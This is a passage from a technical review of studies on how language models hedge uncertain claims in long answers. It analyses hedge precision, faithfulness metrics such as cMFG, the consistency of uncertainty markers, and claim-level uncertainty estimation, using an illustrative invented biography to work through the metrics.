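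A factor above 1 also does not prove that a model can identify which particular facts it lacks. The scores pool all five domains, and a film's original language is surely easier to know than an asteroid's density. A model that hedged every density and nothing else would probably beat random placement, even if it could not identify which densities it knew. Separate scores for each kind of aspect would show how much of the advantage comes from hedging some kinds more than others.

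Mistakes by the judge have the opposite effect. If GPT-4o randomly labels flat statements as hedged, the measured precision moves towards the base rate, which could hide that a model hedges the right claims.

### Do closed models hedge more often than open ones?

The May 2025 version of UNCLE contradicts itself on how open and closed models compare. Yang and colleagues write in the introduction that closed models hedge more often and open models hedge more accurately, but they write the opposite when they discuss the results.

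In the paper's table of scores, precision in long answers ranges from 37% to 58% for the open models and from 8% to 32% for the closed ones. Part of this difference arises because the open models knew less, so any hedge they made was more likely to mark a fact they did not know. The gap is smaller relative to the base rate of unknown facts. Precision is 1.1 to 1.7 times that rate for the open models and 0.3 to 1.3 times for the closed ones.

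The calculated hedging rates only weakly support the introduction's claim about frequency. Closed models hedged 3.0% of their aspects on average and open models 1.7%, but without GPT-4 the average for closed models falls to 1.8%. GPT-4's scores also don't add up, so there is no good evidence that either group hedges more in long answers.

### The same fact in a short answer

A model may leave a fact unhedged in a paragraph because it is not uncertain about the fact, or because something about writing a paragraph suppresses the hedge. The short questions help to separate these possibilities because they came with almost the same instruction to express uncertainty, but applied it to a single fact.

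Judging by their scores, all ten models hedge more often in short answers than in paragraphs. For the open models, whose figures are consistent, the share of hedged answers ranges from 1.7% to 6.8% in short answers and from 0.5% to 3.5% in paragraphs. Mixtral 8x7B hedged 6.6% of the time in short answers and 1.4% in paragraphs.

Yang and colleagues also compared the two formats fact by fact. Mistral 7B stated 84.5% of the facts without hedging in either format. It hedged another 14.3% only in the short answer, and 0.2% in both. So when it hedged a fact in the short answer, it also hedged it in the paragraph about one time in seventy. For Mixtral 8x7B, the figures were 21.9% and 1.0%, or about one time in twenty-three. The exact rates are doubtful because both breakdowns contain far more short-answer hedges than the main scores imply (14.5% instead of 5.6% for Mistral 7B), but the breakdowns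 and the main scores both show less hedging in paragraphs.

In UNCLE, the model hedged a sizeable number of facts when a question asked about each one alone, but stated the same facts without a hedge when writing a paragraph. This is some of the paper's best evidence that a lack of uncertainty does not fully explain missing hedges.

The extra hedges in short answers were poorly placed, though. Precision was lower than in paragraphs for nine of the ten models, and recall remained below 6% for all of them. For both versions of Mistral and both of Qwen2, precision fell below the base rate. Mixtral 8x7B's precision was 22%, while random hedging would have given 27%, so it was more likely to hedge a known fact than an unknown one.

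The strict test may explain this odd result. If a model hedges facts it is unsure of but that count as known, and states without hedging the errors it is confident in, its precision will drop below chance even though its hedges match its uncertainty. The published scores can't confirm this because they don't separate the known facts a model is unsure of from those it is confident in.

### Examples and second drafts

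A plain instruction may be too weak a prompt. Yang and colleagues tried three alternatives on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The first gave the model ten sample questions with hedged answers. The second gave both a hedged and an unhedged answer to each sample question, for contrast. The third had the model write a draft and then revise it to express uncertainty about the claims it was unsure of.

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B, recall | Llama 3 8B, precision | Mistral 7B, recall | Mistral 7B, precision |
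|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1.1% | 41.2% | 2.2% | 46.7% |
| Ten hedged examples | 12.5% | 64.0% | 7.0% | 50.6% |
| Hedged and unhedged pairs | 11.4% | 51.1% | 2.8% | 46.8% |
| Revision of a draft | 12.4% | 37.2% | 8.6% | 43.1% |

The base rate, the share of all facts that the model does not know, is about 38% for Llama and 42% for Mistral. Ten examples led Llama to hedge more and raised the precision of its hedges to 1.7 times the base rate. Revising a finished draft also produced more hedges, but in both models they marked unknown facts about as often as random hedges would. No prompt raised recall in paragraphs above 12.5%, so at least seven out of eight unknown facts still had no hedge.

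In short answers, the example prompts had a very different effect on Llama. With ten hedged examples, it hedged 86% of the facts it did not know, but it left only 23% of the facts it did know unhedged. By the same calculation as before, it hedged about 80% of all its short answers. Its precision was 41%, barely above the base rate, so its hedges were almost as uninformative as a blanket caveat.

Llama hedged far too little in paragraphs but hedged nearly everything in short answers, even though the type of prompt and the facts were the same. The examples changed how often it hedged much more than how well it chose which facts to hedge. Mistral reacted less strongly. With ten examples, it hedged 58% of its unknown facts in short answers and still stated 68% of its known facts correctly.

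### When the model chooses what to write about

UNCLE prescribes the content of each answer, whereas LoGU, the earlier study by Yang and colleagues, used looser requests and let the model choose the details. LoGU took its questions from three collections: biographies of 500 people of varying fame, LongFact's 1,140 questions on 38 topics, and WildHallu, a set of 7,917 subjects from a million real conversations with chatbots. It tested the same two small models with the same four types of prompt.

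LoGU reports only hedge precision, judged by its one-question test. The table shows this precision for each prompt, in percent. The first row instead shows the share of wrong claims in answers when the models were not told to hedge.

| Prompt | Mistral 7B: biographies | LongFact | WildHallu | Llama 3 8B: biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wrong claims, no instruction* | *61.2* | *13.8* | *28.5* | *48.1* | *14.5* | *25.6* |
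| Instruction only | 76.6 | 29.9 | 48.6 | 65.4 | 30.4 | 45.8 |
| Ten hedged examples | 74.8 | 32.4 | 57.3 | 69.1 | 40.6 | 48.6 |
| Hedged and unhedged pairs | 66.7 | 35.1 | 51.6 | 46.3 | 42.2 | 48.1 |
| Revision of a draft | 57.4 | 42.4 | 50.6 | 40.5 | 27.2 | 28.7 |

The biographies seem to have the best hedging by a wide margin, but they also contain the most errors, so even careless hedges are more likely to be justified there.

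The previous section divided precision by the error rate to allow for this, but the maximum of that ratio depends on the error rate. With an error rate of 61%, even perfect hedges would have a precision only 1.6 times the error rate, while on LongFact it could be seven times the error rate. This section therefore compares odds, which have no such limit. When Mistral wrote biographies with the plain instruction, the odds that a hedge was justified were 3.3 to 1 and the odds that a claim in general was wrong were 1.6 to 1, a ratio of 2.1. The ratio was 2.7 for LongFact and 2.4 for WildHallu. For Llama, it was 2.0 for biographies, 2.6 for LongFact and 2.5 for WildHallu.

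On this measure, the models placed their hedges about equally well on all three collections, though slightly worse on biographies. Precision ranged from 30% to 77% mostly because the models' error rates differed.

Yang and colleagues interpret their results more harshly, concluding that prompted models are "merely mimicking uncertainty expressions". But if the models were only mimicking, the odds for hedged claims would be no better than for an average claim, so a factor of two or more suggests that the hedges carry some information. In a further test, on a set of ambiguous factual questions called ASQA, the factor was 3.8 for both models.

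However, these figures may overstate the models' advantage over chance. The error rate describes the claims that a model makes when nobody asks it to hedge. A sentence such as "I am not sure whether she had children" may introduce a subject that the model would otherwise have left out, and the model probably fails short questions on such subjects more often than on its usual ones. The true base rate for hedged claims would then be higher than the error rate, and the advantage smaller. UNCLE avoids this problem by fixing which aspects the answers cover, and there the same two models had odds only 1.1 and 1.2 times those of random placement. UNCLE's stricter test may also explain some of the difference between the two sets of results.

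In LoGU, the prompt to revise a draft also did badly on biographies. For both models, its precision there was lower than the share of wrong claims in an ordinary answer, but on LongFact it gave Mistral the highest precision of the four prompts. The prompt with hedged and unhedged pairs gave Llama its best result on LongFact and nearly its worst on biographies, so none of the four prompts is reliably better than the others.

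### Saying less instead of hedging

The example prompts may not have taught models to express uncertainty. Yang and colleagues describe their sample answers as containing explicit expressions of uncertainty, but the one they print, about a Kenyan health website, is two general sentences with no such expressions. In the prompt that pairs good and bad answers, the "bad" answer to the same question is longer and adds details about telemedicine, insurance and a monitoring app. Similarly, in the sample for revision, a draft about a Mexican drug trafficker gives his date and place of birth, and the revised version drops both without expressing any doubt.

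A model that imitated these samples would learn to leave out doubtful details. This is a reasonable way to avoid errors, but it gives the reader no hedges that show which claims are uncertain. If the other samples are similar, the results are weaker evidence about learning to hedge from examples than a reader would expect from the methods' names.

Models also said less when they had only the instruction to express uncertainty. On LongFact, Mistral made about 28 correct and 4.6 wrong claims per answer without the instruction, and about 14 correct and 1.9 wrong claims with it. Llama's correct claims fell by half, from about 44 to 22. These counts of correct claims are calculated from the wrong-claim counts and factual accuracy that LoGU reports. Because the models dropped many correct claims along with the wrong ones, factual accuracy rose by only two to four percentage points.

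With the same instruction, Mistral kept almost all of its correct claims in biographies, and its wrong claims fell from 27.9 to 22.3 per biography. So many errors remained that a precision of 77% gives a misleading impression of what the reader received.

More examples did not always reduce errors either. On WildHallu, ten examples raised Mistral's wrong claims from 8.3 to 10.1 per answer while factual accuracy hardly changed, so the answers must have become longer. The same prompt had the highest hedge precision of the four on that collection, which shows that a model can place its hedges better and still make more mistakes.

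### What prompted models hedge about

Yang and colleagues also examined what the hedges in the biographies were about. They defined eight categories, such as dates and personal life, and had GPT-4o assign each hedge to one. They separated justified hedges from unjustified ones.

A large share of the prompted models' justified hedges were about personal life. In a typical sentence, the model wrote that it had no detailed information about someone's early life. Specific hedges, such as "I am not sure when Annabel was born", were much less common. Dates became a leading category only after training. The unjustified hedges were spread fairly evenly across the categories.

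Broad hedges may count as justified so often because they are hard to get wrong. Almost any model lacks some detail of almost anyone's early life, so a general hedge about that period is nearly always true. A hedge on a birth year is more likely to be unjustified because the model may well be able to give the year correctly. A precision score gives the broad hedge as much credit as the specific one unless the judge filters out broad hedges.

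Yang and colleagues note that general hedges do little to prevent errors in important details. For example, a model writing a botanist's biography can say that it knows little about her early life and still state that she was born in 1902. The general hedge gives readers no specific reason to doubt the year, and they might even take the exact date as a sign that the model knew it.

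## Does the wording of each claim follow the model's own confidence?

UNCLE and LoGU judge a hedge by whether the model can give the right answer. The other standard, faithfulness, judges it by whether the model itself is unsure. Yona and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that, under this standard, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it could easily give a conflicting one.

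Models also do poorly by this standard. They state almost every claim without hedging unless they are instructed to express uncertainty, and even then their wording follows their confidence only weakly. But nearly all the evidence comes from short answers, and the usual score can improve when a model hedges indiscriminately.

### How the scoring works

In 2024, Yona and colleagues proposed the procedure that later studies adapted. A language model acting as judge extracts each assertion from an answer, without its hedges, and scores its decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give the assertion from the answer's wording alone. Unlike UNCLE's single "uncertain" label, this score distinguishes "I'm almost sure" from "I have no idea, but".

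Intrinsic confidence is the share of 20 repeated answers that do not contradict the original assertion, so nine contradictions give 0.55. Answers that differ only in detail count as agreement. For example, "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" are compatible birthplaces for Obama, but a test that required each answer to imply the other would count them as different and understate the model's confidence.

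The faithfulness of an answer is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

The score uses the absolute gap between wording and confidence, so a needless hedge lowers it as much as a missing hedge when the gaps are the same size. Wording that matches the model's confidence on every claim scores 1.

LoGU accepts hedges that withhold the fact, such as "I am not sure when she was born", but here they count as declining to answer, and the score excludes all declined questions. In the 2024 tests, models declined 1% of questions under a plain prompt and 10% when told to hedge.

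### Four claims from one biography

Four claims from the Ellvand biography show how the placement of hedges affects the score. As before, none of the twenty new answers contradicts her profession or the expeditions to Svalbard, and eleven agree that she studied in Copenhagen. Suppose nine agree on 1951 as the date of her field guide. The other columns give the decisiveness of each claim in three versions of the text.

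| Claim | Intrinsic confidence | Same hedge on every claim | Targeted hedges | Misplaced hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| She led two expeditions | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| She studied in Copenhagen | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Her guide appeared in 1951 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **Average** | **0.75** | **0.75** | **0.75** | **0.75** |
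| **Faithfulness** | | **0.75** | **0.975** | **0.50** |

Using the same hedge everywhere gives gaps of 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.30, so the faithfulness is 0.75. Targeted hedges leave gaps of 0.05 on the two doubtful claims. Misplaced hedges make her profession sound doubtful and the uncertain date sound certain, which lowers the faithfulness to 0.50.

All three versions have an average decisiveness of 0.75, the same as the model's average confidence, so all three would score as perfect if only the averages were compared. The size of the gap between decisiveness and confidence has to be measured for each claim before averaging. Otherwise, hedges on the wrong claims cancel out the missing ones.

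A version with no hedges has gaps of 0, 0, 0.45 and 0.55, so it scores 0.75, the same as uniform hedging. Readers can't tell from either version which claims are doubtful.

### Why 0.5 is not always the score for uninformative wording

Averaging faithfulness over many answers favours models that are usually confident. If a model never hedges, the faithfulness of a one-claim answer equals the model's confidence in that claim. Suppose such a model answers 90 questions with a confidence of 0.95 and 10 with a confidence of 0.05. Its average faithfulness is 0.86, even though it words the ten low-confidence answers the same way as the others.

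Yona and colleagues therefore use a score called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort answers into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin and then average the ten results. This gives rare low-confidence answers as much weight as common high-confidence ones. A model that never hedges scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin, 0.15 in the next and so on up to 0.95 in the highest, which averages to 0.5.

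They treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence, and say that a model scores 0.5 if it always answers decisively or chooses its decisiveness at random. Always answering decisively does give 0.5, but choosing at random does so only if the choice is between complete certainty and complete doubt. If every answer has the same decisiveness *d* and all ten bins contain answers, the average gap is about (*d*² + (1 − *d*)²) / 2, so cMFG is about 0.5 + *d*(1 − *d*).

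| Wording chosen without regard to confidence | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always fully decisive | 0.50 |
| Always at 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Always at 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Always at 0.5 | 0.75 |
| At a random level, evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |

A cMFG score between 0.5 and 0.75 doesn't by itself show that a model's wording follows its confidence at all, because cMFG corrects for how confident a model is but not for how much it hedges. A model that began every answer with "the odds are about even, but" would score 0.75, even though readers couldn't use that wording to tell which answers were doubtful.

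The average decisiveness can sometimes show whether a model's wording follows its confidence. If the average stays at 0.9, wording unrelated to confidence can't score above 0.59, so a model that scored 0.70 with that average would have to be placing at least some hedges according to its confidence.

### What the models scored

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of 932 questions. One set came from PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and works, and the other from Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries. With a plain prompt, none of the five models hedged any answer, although even the most confident model had an average confidence of only about 0.8 on PopQA. Their cMFG scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57.

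An instruction to hedge uncertain answers raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on PopQA but only to 0.59 on Natural Questions. GPT-4 scored 0.58 on PopQA and 0.57 on Natural Questions. The researchers then added four sample answers to the prompt, two confident and two suitably hedged. GPT-4 rose to 0.63 on PopQA, while Gemini Ultra fell to 0.53. An instruction to give a vaguer answer when unsure of the details made almost no difference to any model's score.

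Gemini Ultra's score of 0.70 is about what a model would get if its decisiveness were always 0.7, so the plots of individual answers are better evidence than the score. For two of the best combinations of model and prompt, these plots show only a weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and stated others without hedging even though their repeated answers conflicted.

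*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models, including GPT-4o-Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. It used 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets, which cover obscure facts, school science, competition mathematics, unanswerable questions and other tasks. Without an instruction to hedge, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best prompt for each model and dataset, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. No single prompt was best for every model and dataset, and larger models scored only slightly higher than smaller ones from the same family.

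Some of these scores are too low to be accurate measures of how well wording follows confidence. If all ten bins contain answers, even wording that ran exactly opposite to confidence would score at least 0.2. Yet without an instruction, GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both score 0.00 on HaluEval, where the model has to decide whether a proposed answer contains a hallucination, probably because some bins are empty. Gemini's best average of 0.61 includes another 0.00 on HaluEval and would be 0.67 without it, so small differences between models mean little.

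The paper's own method, also called MetaFaith, adds a longer instruction that describes the model as highly aware of its own certainty and lists hedging phrases with matching probabilities. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the instructions. People preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the simple instruction in 83% of comparisons. On PopQA, the researchers also tried the list of phrases without the description of self-awareness.

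| Model | Simple instruction | List of phrases only | List and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The list of phrases alone accounts for more than half of the gain in every model. This may be mainly because the models hedge more often and more strongly, since uniform hedging can earn up to 0.75. But the table doesn't rule out better placement, and the description adds something beyond the list. To tell the two explanations apart, a study would have to compare the MetaFaith score with the score of the same hedges shuffled at random among the answers.

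Yona and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. They don't name the models, but the range closely matches the results from 2024 and 2025. They interpret it as weak alignment between wording and confidence. The correlations support that interpretation better than the range does, because uninformative wording can produce any score between 0.5 and 0.7.

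They also warn that a model could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions a rare name. Its wording would then follow its confidence to some extent, because models are less sure of obscure subjects, but it wouldn't depend on what the model knew about that particular person. A model that uses such a shortcut could still have a high cMFG.

### Does "probably" keep its meaning?

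Decisiveness depends on how people understand a hedge, but a model might use hedges differently. If it wrote "perhaps" only when 90% of its repeated answers agreed, it would sound too doubtful, but readers could correct for this as long as it always used the word that way.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested this possibility in May 2026 on 13 models and 11 datasets. The models include GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than any in UNCLE. For each hedge phrase, the researchers averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over the sentences that contained it, then measured how far this average was from the model's confidence in new sentences with the same phrase.

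Within one dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16. When the researchers applied the averages from one dataset to another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a reader who had learned what its hedges meant on one kind of question would misjudge its confidence on another by 26 percentage points on average.

Part of the change is related to how difficult the questions are. In all 13 models, the confidence behind a marker tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, though for Gemini 3.1 Pro the relation was very weak. "Probably" in an answer to an easy question may therefore reflect less doubt than the same word in an answer to a hard one. A biography mixes easy and hard facts, so the meaning of a marker could shift from one sentence to the next, although the study did not test this.

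A model can have a small error because its confidence is about the same whichever marker it uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 0.08 within a dataset and 0.12 between datasets, but its average confidence hardly varied from marker to marker. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages was only 8% of their mean. If "certainly" and "possibly" both accompany a confidence of about 0.9, each word predicts the confidence well but doesn't help a reader choose which claim to check.

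The models were more consistent in how they ranked their markers. If one marker accompanied higher confidence than another on one dataset, it usually did so on others, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. But the researchers had counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, and much of the agreement came from that category. When they removed unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, though it stayed the same for Qwen3 1.7B. For most models, a reader can learn more from whether a sentence contains a hedge than from which hedge it contains.

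### From short answers to long ones

None of these three studies asks the model for an answer with several claims. In the 2024 tests, an answer was typically a single assertion. MetaFaith's tasks ask for one answer each, sometimes just the letter of a multiple-choice option, with responses limited to 250 tokens (word pieces). The marker study tells the model to answer succinctly. These studies therefore show whether a model hedges on the right questions, which is only indirect evidence of whether it would hedge the right claims in a long answer such as a biography. The results may not carry over, because models in UNCLE often hedged a fact in a short answer but stated it flatly in a paragraph.

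Misplaced hedges barely lower the faithfulness score of a long answer, although the formula can handle any number of claims. Suppose a biography makes 35 claims, and the model is sure of 33 and has a confidence of 0.5 in the other two. If the two doubtful claims are hedged at 0.5, the score is a perfect 1. Without hedges, it is 0.97. If both hedges are moved to claims the model is sure of, four claims have a gap of 0.5 between wording and confidence, but the score is still 0.94.

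Sorting individual claims into bins by confidence would give the doubtful ones their own share of the score. Sorting whole answers by their average confidence, as cMFG does, would still leave those claims with little weight, because most biographies would land in the upper bins.

Repeated answers are also harder to compare when the model chooses which details to include. Suppose one biography says Ellvand catalogued mosses and twenty new ones don't mention mosses. None of them contradicts the claim, so the 2024 formula gives it a confidence of 1, as if all twenty had confirmed it. MetaFaith instead lets the judge answer "not applicable", which counts as half a contradiction. That would give the claim a confidence of 0.5, but a model can leave out a detail because it is minor rather than doubtful.

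The decisiveness scores are also imprecise. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers rate how much confidence hedged sentences convey, from 0 to 100. When GPT-5 scored the same sentences with the 2024 decisiveness prompt, its mean squared error against the average human ratings was 278, or a typical error of about 17 points. A small model trained on human ratings had a typical error of 7 points. Readers probably disagree more than these figures suggest, because Tao and colleagues discarded about three-quarters of the 50,000 ratings, including those far from the average for their level of confidence. Scoring errors of this size may partly cancel out over a thousand answers, but they matter when judging whether a single claim has the right hedge.

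How to measure intrinsic confidence is even less settled. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applies three estimates to the same texts, the step-by-step reasoning that some models write before they answer. One estimate relies mainly on the model's internal states, one on the probabilities of the words it generates, and one on whether it continues consistently when the researchers restart it partway through. The table shows averages over five datasets. The faithfulness scores use a modified form of cMFG, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

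| Estimate based on | DeepSeek-R1-8B: confidence | DeepSeek-R1-8B: faithfulness | QwQ-32B: confidence | QwQ-32B: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Word probabilities | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Repeated continuations | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The two models' rankings for confidence and faithfulness change with the confidence estimate used, although the wording of their texts stays the same. DeepSeek-R1-8B is more confident than QwQ-32B when confidence is estimated from word probabilities, but less confident by the other two estimates. It is more faithful than QwQ-32B on the first two estimates and slightly less faithful on the third.

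MetaFaith shows that scores for short answers also depend on how confidence is measured. With the simple instruction on PopQA, GPT-4o-Mini scores 0.57 when its confidence is measured from repeated answers, 0.41 when it is measured by the probability the model gives to its own answer being true, and 0.36 when the model states it as a percentage. The researchers left the last two measures out of their main experiments partly because they agreed poorly with the models' wording. That choice probably inflates the main scores, because they are meant to test that agreement.

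## Could a model tell which of its claims are doubtful?

A model can fail to hedge its wrong claims for two reasons. It may have no usable signal of which claims are wrong, as with the Svalbard expeditions, which the imagined model repeats every time. Or it may have a signal but leave it out of the text. The models in UNCLE hedged at most 6% of the facts they did not know, and either reason could explain that. Teaching a model to write differently can only help in the second case.

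Researchers can study a model's signals of doubt separately from its wording. They estimate how doubtful each claim is from the model's behaviour or internal states, then measure how well the estimates separate right claims from wrong ones.

### Comparing a biography with other versions of it

The simplest method has the model write the same biography several more times and counts how many of the new versions support each claim. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compare it with more complicated ones. With a last step added for hedging, it works like this:

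1. The model writes a biography, and a language model splits it into atomic claims.
2. The model receives the same request *m* more times, at a setting that lets its answers vary.
3. For each claim *s* and each new biography *y*, a second model estimates the probability *p*(*y*, *s*) that the biography implies the claim.
4. The confidence in *s* is the average of these probabilities, (1/*m*) × Σ *p*(*y*, *s*).
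5. Every claim with a confidence below a chosen threshold gets a hedge.

Suppose the model writes five new biographies of Marit Ellvand, and each either clearly supports a claim or does not.

| Claim | Support | The other new biographies | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | 5/5 | | yes |
| Botanist | 5/5 | | yes |
| Two expeditions to Svalbard | 5/5 | | no |
| Born in Bergen | 4/5 | no birthplace | yes |
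| Worked in Tromsø | 4/5 | no workplace | yes |
| Studied in Copenhagen | 3/5 | Oslo | yes |
| Died in 1977 | 3/5 | no date of death | yes |
| Catalogued mosses | 2/5 | no mention of mosses | yes |
| Field guide in 1951 | 2/5 | other years | no |
| Born in 1902 | 1/5 | other years | no |

With a threshold of one half, the model hedges its claims about the mosses, the field guide and the year of birth. Two of these are wrong, and the model fails to hedge one other wrong claim, about the expeditions, so precision and recall are both 2/3. The AUROC is 14.5/21, or 0.69. At any threshold where the model hedges the expeditions claim, it also hedges the other nine.

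The hedge on the mosses is unnecessary and appears only because the method counts a version that leaves a claim out as not supporting it. If omissions counted as agreement, the AUROC in this example would rise to 0.81. But when Bouchard and colleagues compared the two rules on real answers, counting only explicit support worked better for every model and question set. Details that other versions leave out are apparently wrong more often than details they repeat.

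*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) turns the same information into a network. Each biography and each claim is a point, and a line connects a claim to every biography that supports it. The number of lines at a claim is the simple count from the table. The paper's best measure, closeness centrality, is based on the average distance from a claim to all other points. It gives a higher score to a claim whose supporting biographies also contain many widely shared claims than to one that appears only in a biography unlike the others.

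Also in 2024, Farquhar and colleagues extended semantic entropy to biographies. A language model turns each statement into a question that the statement would answer, and the tested model answers it several times. A program then groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If eleven of twenty answers name Copenhagen and nine name Oslo, the entropy is 0.99 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups. For the Svalbard expeditions, the entropy is 0, the value for complete certainty.

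### How well the estimates find errors

Bouchard and colleagues tested these methods on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The models wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model wrote ten alternative versions of every answer, and a language model checked the claims against Wikipedia. The table gives each method's range of AUROC across the five models, using the best variant of the method.

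| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the alternative answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph-based scores | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Separate questions about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Best score for whole sentences | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

The simple count was never more than 0.01 below the best method, and using more than five alternative answers brought almost no gain. Separate questions did badly, partly because many atomic claims don't convert well into questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian and a writer, so varying answers don't indicate an error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the answer. Farquhar and colleagues had got better results using larger units that contained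 several claims.

In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) took methods for estimating uncertainty in short answers and adapted them to assess individual claims by Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. The methods nearly always worked better with five questions per claim than with one, but they still performed noticeably worse than on short trivia questions.

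Bouchard and colleagues also removed the least supported claims from the answers. When they dropped half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. If the model had hedged those claims instead, about 45% of the hedged claims would have been wrong, compared with 28% of all claims. The hedges would have covered about 82% of all errors. That is far better than any hedging by the prompted models in UNCLE, but half of the claims in each biography would be hedged.

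The right threshold also depends on the subject. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds to catch a given share of wrong answers and tested them on trivia questions answered by Llama 3 8B. Thresholds set on other trivia questions usually missed their target by less than 5 percentage points, while those set on mathematics problems missed it by 7 to 30 points. A threshold that suits one kind of question could therefore produce far too many or too few hedges on another.

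A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated on average but still poor at separating its true claims from its false ones. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* by Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) reports that GPT-4o's confidence scores for its claims on trivia questions differed from its accuracy by only 0.006 on average. Yet the scores had an AUROC of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On questions designed around common misconceptions, that average difference rose to 0.41 because GPT-4o stated false claims confidently.

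### Ranking claims within one answer

Most AUROC figures for biographies compare claims about different people, so they are a poor guide to hedging within a single biography. In FActScore, ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 80% for well-known people to 16% for obscure ones. Suppose a method gives every claim about a well-known person the same high confidence and every claim about an obscure person the same low confidence. With equal numbers of claims from both groups, its AUROC is 0.82. But it ranks the claims within each biography no better than chance, and hedges based on it would mark every claim about an obscure person.

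Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, measured the two kinds of ranking separately. Their benchmark, SALT, uses tasks that have exactly one correct long answer, so a program can check each unit (a number, letter or word) by its position, without a language model as judge. The main tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting a program's output, deducing truth values, converting a DNA sequence to its complement and collecting words of one category from a text. They analyzed over 50,000 units and more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

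The confidence estimates came mainly from token probabilities, which a model assigns to the pieces of text it generates. When Amit and colleagues compared only units from the same answer, AUROC for many models was between 0.45 and 0.7. Rankings of whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, were more reliable than those of single units. In prose, however, Bouchard and colleagues found that estimates for single claims outperformed those for sentences, so the best unit size seems to depend on the task and the method.

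SALT also compares ordinary models with versions trained to reason step by step before answering. Amit and colleagues report that reasoning improved precision, here the share of units that were correct, by 78% relative to the ordinary version. AUROC fell by 23%, meaning that token probabilities were worse at picking out the remaining mistakes. Reasoning models also looked better calibrated, but their higher accuracy explained the improvement.

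These tasks require calculation from material in the prompt, whereas a biography depends mostly on recall. Token probabilities are also a weak signal in prose. SALT therefore doesn't show how well a model could rank the claims in a biography, but it is a reason to treat the higher figures for biographies with caution.

### Errors that follow from earlier errors

Agreement between versions can also mislead when one mistake shapes everything after it. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026), a study of "interrogative" uncertainty estimation, shows a biography in which a model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a life to match. Several new versions are similar, so counting the versions that support the invention would give it high confidence. But the model's answers vary when it is asked separately about the person's profession.

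IUQ therefore combines the two approaches. The model writes five versions of an answer, then answers separate questions that test each claim without the surrounding text. The same model estimates what share of these short answers contradict the claim or those before it. A claim's "faithfulness" is 1 minus this share. Contradictions also count against later claims, but less so the further away those claims are.

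Fan and colleagues tested IUQ on biographies of 50 people and on 50 LongFact topics. Average faithfulness on the biographies was 0.93 for GPT-4o, 0.82 for Llama 3.3 70B and about 0.7 for Qwen2, Gemma 3 and Mistral. On LongFact, which covers better-known subjects, it was at least 0.91 for all five models. The researchers interpret low faithfulness as a tendency to invent details for the sake of consistency, but contradictions alone don't establish that cause, because a model that guessed each detail independently would also contradict itself.

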